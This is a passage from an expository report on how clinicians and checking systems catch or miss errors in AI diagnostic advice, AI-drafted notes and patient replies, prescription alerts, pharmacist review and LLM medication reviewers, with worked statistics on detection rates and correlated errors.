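In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded what doctors thought before receiving advice, so that they could tell whether the advice changed the doctors' minds for better or worse. They built an assistant called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which searches guidelines and a textbook and includes the passages it used in its answers.

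The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, and 20 of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. The physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and rated whether each passage supported it. She could then keep her own answer or change it.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

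Chanda and colleagues used two measures to separate good reliance from bad. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the adoption of correct advice. It covers only decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. There were 171 of these, and the physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110:

RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is resistance to wrong advice. It covers only decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. There were 48 of these, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31:

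RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

The ideal is to score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. A doctor who always followed CORA would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and a doctor who always ignored it would score the reverse.

The RSR count includes only 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians overturned. In the other six cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer, but the physician changed it anyway. Some people will evidently change a right answer when given a second chance, whatever the AI advises.

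The averages conceal a large difference between advice that seemed well supported and advice that did not:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA gave a wrong answer that none of its citations seemed to support, the physicians almost always kept their correct answer. They gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when a citation did seem to support the wrong one.

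The resistance figures are based on only 23 decisions in one group and 25 in the other, so one different decision would change either percentage by about four points. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% and 79.2% to 100%. They don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true size of the difference is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the difference the citations caused, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the quality of the citations or include a group without them. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

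Relying on citations was sensible in this experiment. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But this approach fails when a cited passage covers the right disease and lacks the fact needed to answer the question. For the man with pain in his side, the assistant could cite a genuine guideline on the symptoms of kidney stones, and the doctor could agree with all of it without learning whether the man has a stone.

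Checking references was easier for the physicians than it is for most doctors at work, because the passages were already on the screen with the relevant sentences highlighted.

### Experience and time pressure

Experienced doctors generally rely on AI less. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but they still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. In the tumour-cell experiment, Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was about 0.5. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so specialists with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five.

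Lower reliance is an advantage only if doctors reject the advice that is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues used a scale that counts movement towards both good and bad estimates, so a lower score could also mean that a specialist ignored useful help. Medical Economics, reporting on an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, describes people's tendency to distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

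Knowledge of the specific condition may matter more than years in practice. Among the primary care physicians in the skin study, the deferential ones had been less accurate before they saw any advice. This follows partly from the definition of deferential, because a physician who can't recognise a condition alone is unlikely to be right when the AI is wrong. Even so, the doctors who most need help are less able to notice when the advice is wrong.

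The evidence on time pressure is weaker. The pathology specialists judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown, which raised the AI's weight in their final estimates from 0.41 to 0.48. But they were no more likely to follow the AI from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues found 19 such switches in 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases in each group are too few to be sure of the difference.

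A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of a crowded emergency department, which comes from other patients waiting and lasts all day. Outside medicine, some researchers have found that people rely on automation more when they are short of time, and others have found the opposite.

### Blind deference or imperfect judgement

These experiments may show that doctors can tell good advice from bad, though imperfectly, and gain from it on balance. They may instead show that doctors defer blindly, which would make their review nearly worthless. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) is closer to the first view and treats deference as depending on the person and the task.

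The CORA study fits the second reading better, since physicians who deferred blindly would have resisted none of the wrong advice. But its counts also show what blind deference would have achieved. CORA gave the right answer in 644 of the 736 decisions, which allows a comparison of four ways to use it:

| What the physicians do | Correct final answers | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
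| Ignore CORA | 521 (70.8%) | 0 |
| What they actually did | 608 (82.6%) | 17 |
| Always follow CORA | 644 (87.5%) | 48 |
| Always pick the right answer if either they or CORA had it | 692 (94.0%) | 0 |

The physicians would have answered more questions correctly if they had followed CORA every time, because they rejected good advice in 61 decisions and accepted bad advice in 17. Other studies have also found physicians reluctant to follow good AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to an LLM had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

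Blind deference is still not a good policy. It would have nearly tripled the number of correct answers that doctors gave up because of wrong advice. Giving up a correct diagnosis of a leaking aorta also does more harm than missing a rash, although exam questions count these mistakes equally.

The quality of the AI also affects whether doctors gain on balance. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led inexperienced residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. The pathology specialists had a less dependable system, which detected cells very accurately in only about half of the images. Following its advice moved their estimates across the 25% threshold 67 times, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Their estimates still moved closer to the truth on average,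 so whether the system helped depends on whether one measures the error in percentage points or the number of correct treatment decisions.

Across studies of diagnosis, *AI Consilium* finds that clinicians with an LLM do better on average than clinicians without one, although the size of the benefit varies and publication bias remains a concern. The imperfect-judgement explanation is therefore better supported. It supports giving doctors good AI tools, but offers little support for relying on doctors to catch the tools' errors.

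The 64.6% resistance rate excludes every case in which the physician was wrong at first. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. In 44 of them the physician had also been wrong at first, and none of those ended with a correct answer. The physicians finished with the right answer in only 31 of the 92, a detection rate of 34%, compared with the 60% assumed in the earlier calculation. A doctor with a real patient can examine the patient, order a scan or call a colleague, and might do better than that if she has a reason to doubt the first answer.

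## What slips through when clinicians edit AI-written notes and replies

A suggested diagnosis gives the doctor one claim to accept or reject, but a drafted note or letter contains dozens. Most are details about the patient, such as which tablets they take, what their scan showed and what they said about allergies. Medical knowledge is of limited use in checking these. A heart attack in 2009 is as plausible as one in 2019, so to check the date the doctor has to open the record or remember what the patient said.

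At the end of a busy clinic, a doctor will probably rely on memory to check a draft note, and using a draft may weaken that memory. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points to the generation effect: people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it. A doctor who skims a draft may sign it without having gone over the history even once, as she would have done by typing it.

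Once a clinician signs the text, it becomes official, and the next clinician has little reason to doubt it, as with the misread ECG. Errors in a reply to a patient are even less likely to be caught, because the reply goes straight to someone who didn't know the answer.

### How an error in a note spreads

In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe Dutch-language drafts in which the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg" (plant care), an error nobody would act on. They also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the draft for a patient who had only described a history of cancer. A later reader could easily have taken that line for the cardiologist's opinion.

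*One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial note-writing products, describes a consultation in which a clinician mentioned a treatment and then retracted it. Two of the products recorded the treatment as given. If it had been a tetanus booster, a doctor who later saw the patient for a dirty wound might have read the note and decided not to give one.

Wrong drug names can do similar damage. Suppose a patient takes hydroxyzine for itching, but the draft lists hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. At the next visit her blood pressure is high. The doctor concludes that hydralazine, which the patient has never taken, is not working well enough and adds a second blood pressure drug.

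Other AI tools may then repeat the mistake. Pennic (2026), in *Mount Sinai Study*, reports that LLMs are susceptible to medical misinformation in clinical notes. If an LLM copies a false history from a note into a referral letter, a specialist who reads both may think one confirms the other.

### Four flawed replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug. Diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood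 caused by a lack of insulin, can be fatal without urgent treatment.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the flawed AI drafts and only one physician fixed all four. For each flawed draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the error adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only five noticed a case of ketoacidosis.

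Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited, and the rest changed something. At least 13 failed to correct the error in each draft, so at least four edited the draft but still sent it with the error in place.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe. They had some reason to trust it, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error. Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing mostly good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

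All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. In their own practices they would have known some of the patients, which might have helped, but they would also have had a full inbox.

### Two detection rates in one trial

A doctor can be good at removing one kind of error and poor at removing another, even in the same document. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department, which the researchers posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026. They randomised 153 children to discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or to documents that an LLM drafted and a clinician reviewed. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the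 58 drafts, with very different results for two kinds of error:

| Error in the AI draft | Number found | Corrected | Left in | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 18 / 22 = 82% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 6 / 22 = 27% |

In total, the clinicians corrected 24 of 44 errors (55%). This is close to the 60% assumed in the first section's calculation, but it is a poor estimate of the correction rate for either kind of error.

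An unsupported addition is a statement with no basis in the record, such as a follow-up appointment that nobody arranged. The treating doctor may know that she arranged none, and she can correct the error by deleting a line. A wrong expansion replaces a clinician's abbreviation with the wrong term. Suppose a nurse writes "MS" for magnesium sulfate, a treatment for severe asthma, and the draft says "morphine sulfate". The reviewer no longer sees the abbreviation, and emergency departments often use morphine, so the error may not stand out. To correct it, she has to check the chart and work out what the nurse meant.

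Yesil gives a similar explanation, that doctors skim past plausible expansions, but the counts alone can't confirm it. Some doctors may have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it seemed harmless. The counts are also small, with rough 95% confidence intervals of 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. These intervals may be too narrow, because they assume that the errors were independent, and one hurried doctor may have missed several.

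The remaining errors do not seem to have been dangerous. None of the discrepancies in the 117 final physician records was rated seriously consequential, and families understood the discharge information about equally well in both groups. These results are reassuring about common errors but less so about rare ones, because even with no serious discrepancies in 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

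### Serious errors are no easier to catch

The junior clinicians mentioned earlier, who noticed only 15.8% of GPT-4o's hallucinations, did no better on errors with higher clinical stakes, according to Ashoo, and 13% of them found no hallucinations.

A doctor can read more slowly when a patient is very ill, but she can't focus on the dangerous errors before she knows where they are. For example, a wrong potassium result looks the same on the page as a correct one.

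The paediatric clinicians removed 82% of unsupported additions, which are also hallucinations. Part of the difference may be because they were reviewing papers about children their own department had just treated, while the junior clinicians had only simulated cases. The two groups may also have differed in experience, and the drafts came from different models, so neither figure is a safe estimate for another hospital.

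### What editing improves

Even imperfect review can make a draft much better. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians in a Kyoto eye department to edit AI drafts or to write from a template. Seventeen physicians completed documents for six simulated patients. Specialists who didn't know how each document was produced scored the finished documents and the raw AI drafts from 0 to 10.

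| | Raw AI draft | Physician alone | AI draft edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Discharge referral | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The edited referrals were clearly better than those that physicians wrote alone. For summaries, the difference could be due to chance. Only one specialist scored each case, so we don't know whether a second would have agreed. An overall score also rewards clear, concise writing, so a document can gain two points even if a wrong date stays in it.

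Editing can remove useful material as well. In a South Korean study reported in JUCM, an urgent-care journal, six emergency physicians edited 300 AI-drafted discharge notes. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.03 for notes the physicians wrote themselves.

*For the record* reports the most impressive result for human review, which reduced clinically significant errors in notes dictated with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may catch fewer errors in LLM-written notes, because LLMs usually write sentences that make sense, while speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense.

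### Why the number of edits is a poor measure of safety

Software can count the edits doctors make to AI drafts, but the count doesn't measure how much those edits matter to the patient, so it is weak evidence that doctors are checking or that the drafts are good. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* used one such count, the Levenshtein distance, as one measure of accuracy. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Correcting "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one to the distance, while changing "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" adds at least seven and makes no difference to the patient.

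Clinicians make many edits for reasons other than correcting errors. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes doctors who corrected errors but also rewrote text for billing, legal protection and the conventions of their specialty. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), replacement edits more often added expressions of uncertainty than removed them. Such an edit might correct an overconfident diagnosis or just reflect a habit of wording.

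Some clinicians also edit much more than others. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified 28 heavy editors among about 200 clinicians. On average, these heavy editors cut eight times as many everyday terms as the moderate editors, who made up most of the group.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, provide the best evidence that edits mostly reflect personal preference. No clinician edited a draft in their study. Instead, they had LLMs draft replies to patient messages and used another model to compare each draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply that a clinician had written. They calculated two shares:

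precision (P) = share of the draft that the clinician could keep

recall (R) = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains

They then combined P and R as 2PR / (P + R) and treated the result as the expected saving in edits. If a clinician could keep two of a draft's ten sentences, and these supplied two of the five sentences she wanted, P would be 0.2 and R would be 0.4. The expected saving would be 27%, even if the other eight sentences were all true.

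The best models achieved savings of 25–26%. Seegmiller and colleagues then took 40 partly synthetic messages that three clinicians had each answered, and used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. The saving was 24%, so an expert colleague's reply would have needed about as much editing as the best AI draft. Heavy editing is therefore not good evidence that a draft is wrong.

A small edit can also be an important one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, while the physician's reply asked whether she might be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but three small LLMs without special instructions did so in only 2% of their drafts.

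A low number of edits is just as ambiguous. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 AI-written notes and deleted 2,274. The median number of deleted words was zero, so the doctors deleted nothing from at least half of the notes. Either those drafts contained little that was false, or the doctors missed false statements.

Edit counts also leave out the drafts that clinicians reject. Staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). If staff throw away the worst drafts, edits to the rest will make the system look better than it is.

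### Comparing the draft with the signed version

A hospital that saves the raw draft can measure how many of its errors clinicians catch, if it also has the patient's record or a recording of the visit. Someone first checks the draft against that source and lists the errors, then looks for each one in the signed version. The detection rate is the share of listed errors that have been removed. A count of edits doesn't show how many errors the draft contained or how many were removed. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 83% of the drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors in the table still got through.

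The signed version also needs to be checked against the record, because doctors can add mistakes when they edit. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes an LLM that classifies doctors' edits to hospital summaries. Its instructions include a warning that an edit may introduce a new error or add information that the patient's notes don't support.

The result depends on what the checkers count as an error. In *One note in three*, the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97% across different standards. A hospital that counts every trivial error will probably report a lower detection rate than one that counts only dangerous errors, since doctors have little reason to correct the trivial ones.

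Errors are harder to trace when doctors reword the AI's text. In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), doctors in a Dutch hospital copied AI text in 58.5% of admissions, but the text was traceable in only 29.1% of final letters. A doctor who rewrites a paragraph may keep its false claim in her own words, and software that looks only for matching text would count the error as removed.

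Even a careful comparison can't show whether the doctor agreed with an unchanged sentence or never read it. It also can't reveal a mistake in the record itself. In the earlier example of the misread ECG, the draft, the signed note and the record would all contain "atrial fibrillation", so the checker would find no error.

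## Checks on a prescription: alerts, pharmacists and AI reviewers

A wrong prescription can reach the patient the same day, while a false statement in a visit note may sit in the record for years before anyone acts on it. But more people have a chance to stop the prescription. In a hospital, a doctor chooses the drug and dose, software screens the order, a pharmacist reviews it and a nurse gives the drug to the patient.

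All of these checks failed in the case of Paula Hughes, who had broken her arm in a fall. Doctors prescribed her both paracetamol (acetaminophen) and co-codamol, a painkiller that contains paracetamol. The coroner found in *Paula Doreen* (Field, 2025) that all the staff involved knew what co-codamol contains. Yet two doctors, a pharmacist and two nurses missed the duplication. She received the two drugs together three or four times and died of liver failure in a London hospital in January 2022, aged 55.

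The prescribing software could check for duplicates, but the hospital had not adopted that feature. NHS England (2025) told the coroner there was a reasonable likelihood that the feature would have prevented the error. The case did not involve AI, but a drug that an AI model recommends goes through the same checks.

### What each step can detect

| Step | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
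|---|---|---|
| Choice of drug | A drug that doesn't suit the illness or the patient | A wrong diagnosis that the doctor already believes |
| Choice of dose | A dose outside the usual range | A usual dose that is too high for this patient's weight or kidneys |
| Software check for interactions, allergies and duplicates | A clash with something in the record | Medicines bought without a prescription, and allergies nobody recorded |
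| Pharmacist review | Wrong doses, dangerous combinations, missing drugs | Errors that depend on a diagnosis or test result the pharmacist can't see |
| Dispensing and giving the drug | The wrong tablets, strength or patient | A faulty order that staff carry out correctly |
| Follow-up | Side effects, abnormal blood tests, lack of benefit | Slow harm that nobody tests for |

Researchers have paid little attention to follow-up. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors* covers 24 studies of outpatient medication errors, of which 19 measured prescribing errors and only one measured monitoring errors. In Hughes's case, staff had a second chance to catch the error at follow-up. They deleted the duplicate order one afternoon, but nobody recognised that she had already had an overdose until the next morning, too late for the antidote to do much good.

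### Why clinicians override most alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many of them. NHS England gave it as a reason to choose carefully which alerts to switch on. Some hospitals have switched on too many. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medicines in two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts. On the wards, the software produced more than three alerts for each medicine ordered.

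An override isn't necessarily a mistake, because the doctor may know something that the software does not. To find out, researchers look at the patient's record and judge whether the override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 such studies:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
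| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

These ranges are too wide for an average to mean much, and hospitals differ in which alerts they use. A hospital can't tell from a high override rate whether its doctors are careless or its alerts are poor.

Removing unimportant alerts has limited benefit. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in US primary care practices that had already screened out many trivial ones, and clinicians still accepted only 40%. The researchers sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

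Alerts that are harder to dismiss have more effect. In a Chinese hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the prescription did not go ahead after 0.99% of reminders, 54.2% of warnings and 96.91% of mandatory alerts. Some of this difference probably reflects how serious the problems were. A hospital can't make every alert mandatory, since doctors sometimes have good reason to do what the software warns against. NHS England gives the example of ordering paracetamol both as tablets and as a drip, so that nurses can use either.

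### Why most alerts for rare errors are false alarms

Even an accurate alert will usually be wrong if the error it is meant to detect is rare. A 2012 study of English general practice, cited in *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice*, found a serious error in one in 550 prescribed items. Suppose an alert detects 95% of serious errors and also goes off for 5% of items without one. Among 55,000 items, it would detect 95 of the 100 serious errors and raise 2,745 false alarms on the other 54,900 items. Only 95 of the 2,840 alerts, or 3.3%, would be correct.

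The general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of prescriptions with the error, s is the share of errors the alert detects and f is the share of sound prescriptions that trigger it. The same English study found clinically important errors, a broader group, in 5% of items. If p were 5%, half of this alert's warnings would be correct.

A doctor who overrode all 2,840 alerts without reading them would be right about 29 times in 30. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss true alerts.

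Making the alert sensitive enough to detect every serious error would raise the share of true alerts only slightly, to 3.5%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of sound prescriptions would raise it to about 26%. To cut false alarms, the software usually needs more information about the patient, such as whether someone with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken penicillin without a reaction.

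Real alerts can be nearly as unreliable as the invented one. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts is probably higher.

### What pharmacists catch

Pharmacists find many errors that doctors and software miss. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* reports that pharmacists at a Chinese women's and children's hospital intercepted more than 500 prescribing errors in three months, 76 of them severe. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* describes pharmacists at a Saudi clinic who recalculated children's doses themselves. This simple check makes it harder to accept a wrong dose just because it looks reasonable.

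Pharmacists who work alongside doctors can also find missing treatment. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists’ impact on prescribing errors* measured errors in a surgical intensive care unit before and after clinical pharmacists joined. The error rate fell from 14.12% of the monitored medicines to 5.13%, and later to 3.25%. Other changes in the unit may account for part of the fall. The most common error was failing to prescribe a drug the patient needed, which no interaction check would detect.

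The number of errors pharmacists find depends on how the hospital organises their work. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions for intravenous drugs that software had already approved. They rejected 94 of 39,798 under the usual arrangements and 400 of 39,810 under a new pharmacist-led system. If the two sets of prescriptions were equally good, pharmacists working under the usual arrangements let through at least three-quarters of the errors that those working under the new system would have stopped.

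Many pharmacists see only the prescription, so they would miss the earlier enoxaparin error, which only a kidney result reveals. Without the diagnosis, they also can't tell when a correctly written order is for the wrong drug. For example, a pharmacist has no reason to question an order for hydralazine unless it also says that the patient has an itch. Some hospitals therefore use alerts that ask the doctor to state what the drug is for. These alerts can also make the doctor notice that she has picked a drug with a similar name. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* analysed 127,458 of them.

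Reviewers who have the relevant information can still miss an error. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic prescribing systems should consider patients’ weight for supply of oral paracetamol* describes an English patient whose weight had fallen to 39.7 kg. A member of the pharmacy team noticed this and asked for a lower dose of heparin, a blood thinner, but not of paracetamol. The paracetamol dose was too high for her weight and contributed to her death.

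### LLMs as medication reviewers

Most prescribing software can't use what a doctor writes in ordinary sentences, such as "stopped aspirin after a stomach bleed". An LLM can, so it might find errors that fixed rules miss and raise fewer false alarms.

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested whether an LLM helps pharmacists catch prescribing errors. They used 40 invented patients from 16 specialties, whose prescriptions contained 91 errors. Six pharmacists in Singapore reviewed some cases alone and others with comments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. To get credit for an error, the reviewer had to identify it and propose an acceptable solution. Pharmacists alone got credit for 46% of the errors, the LLM alone for 51%, and pharmacists with the LLM for 61%. With so few pharmacists and cases,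 these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.38).

The LLM alone found 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm, and pharmacists with the LLM found 66%, about one and a half times the rate for pharmacists alone. But pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with the LLM (43%) than without it (52%). Ong and colleagues compare this with radiologists performing worse when AI gives them wrong predictions.

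A later study found a much larger benefit. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists in Shanghai reviewed 213 real prescriptions, 62 of which senior pharmacists had judged inappropriate. They caught 34 of the 62 (55%) alone and 61 (98%) with the LLM, which also cut their review time by about half. The LLM alone caught all 62 but also raised 15 false alarms, five of which the pharmacists accepted.

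The tasks were very different. Ong's patients typically had 13 medication orders each, while Liu's prescriptions typically had two items. Most of Liu's errors were drugs that didn't suit the recorded diagnosis, and the software gave the LLM each drug's official leaflet to compare with the diagnosis. LLMs can be poor at this without leaflets. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five LLMs on 270 problems from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The models detected between 45% and 70% of the problems overall, but on average only 41% of the mismatches between drug and diagnosis. The lowest-scoring model, GPT-4o mini, is small and dated.

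Because Liu's LLM flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the study can't show whether pharmacists would notice problems in prescriptions that the LLM had passed. Pharmacists may well check less carefully when the LLM raises no alarm, as people did with the prescribing software in the first section. Liu and colleagues recommend regular audits of prescriptions that the AI has passed. They also calculate that, although 80% of the LLM's alarms were true in their sample, only 35% would be if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate. For an error found in one prescription in 550, the same formula implies that less than 2% of alarms would be true.

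### A test on real NHS records

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. They chose patients with a wide range of medical needs and had 277 left after removing cases with poor data. The model read each patient's coded record, listed any problems and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician judged its answers.

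The model did very well at the first task and much worse at the others:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Notice that a patient has some problem | 206 of 206 patients |
| Identify all the problems correctly | 121 of those 206 |
| Then propose a fully correct solution | 71 of those 121 |
| Raise no alarm when there is no problem | 59 of 71 patients |

The model was therefore completely right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). A pharmacist could use it to decide whose medicines to review first, but would be unwise to act on its recommendations without checking them.

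Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors, such as misstating what a brand of heart tablet contains. In the other 153, the model applied its knowledge badly to the patient or the health service. For example, a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting them all. Another patient took 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets to make up a 3.75 mg dose. The model treated this as a duplicate and advised stopping one, although its instructions included a warning that doctors often combine tablets this way.

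The clinician judged that 92% of the failures would cause mild harm or none if someone followed the advice, and that only one might cause severe harm. This is reassuring, although reviews of long-term medicines present fewer opportunities for severe harm than emergency prescribing does.

The perfect score for detecting problems is less reliable because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging the patient, so a problem that both missed would not lower the score. The model's answers also varied between runs. When Normand and colleagues ran it again, it flagged about 96% of the patients it had flagged the first time. The records had no free-text notes, which may have caused some of the model's mistakes.

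LLM review may still help in everyday care. Normand and colleagues cite a trial covering 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, in which clinicians who had an LLM check their work made 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 70% of what the first let through, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors reach patients. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 30% reach patients.

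Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share m of errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that gets past both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

For 1,000 errors and m = 0.3, the results are:

| Correlation between misses (r) | Missed by the first reviewer | Then caught by the second | Reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 300 | 210 | 90 |
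| 0.5 | 300 | 105 | 195 |
| 1 (identical) | 300 | 0 | 300 |

In Ong's results, pharmacists working with the LLM found 61% of the problems. If the pharmacists and the LLM had missed problems independently, at least one of them would have found 1 − (0.54 × 0.49) = 74%. Either the two missed many of the same problems, or the pharmacists rejected some of the LLM's correct suggestions.

Five people could have stopped the duplicate paracetamol. If each had independently caught 70% of such errors, only about one in 400 would have got past them all. In a large health service, this will occasionally happen by chance, so one death can't prove that their mistakes were connected. But Field found that confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, played a significant part. A nurse who knows that a doctor and a pharmacist have approved an order expects it to be right.

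### When one AI checks another

If one AI model recommends a drug and a second checks the order, they may make some of the same mistakes. Developers train LLMs on much of the same text, so an outdated dose that is common online can mislead both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly between models that share a developer or basic design and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A hospital that buys the two best models available may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

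Buying from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations concern the size of forecasting errors, so they can't simply replace r in the formula above. None of these three studies tested prescribing. The NOHARM results described earlier suggest that a second company's model is still a better checker than the first model reviewing itself.

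Agreement between two models is weak evidence that a prescription is safe. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for errors by finding contradictions in what models assert, and points out that this method misses consistent mistakes that the models share, because these produce no contradictions.

Two models can also make the same error because they have the same information. If the record lacks a kidney result, neither can detect that a standard dose is too high, even if their designs differ. A simple rule that blocks the order until someone enters a recent kidney result would catch that error.

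## Arranging review so that more errors are caught

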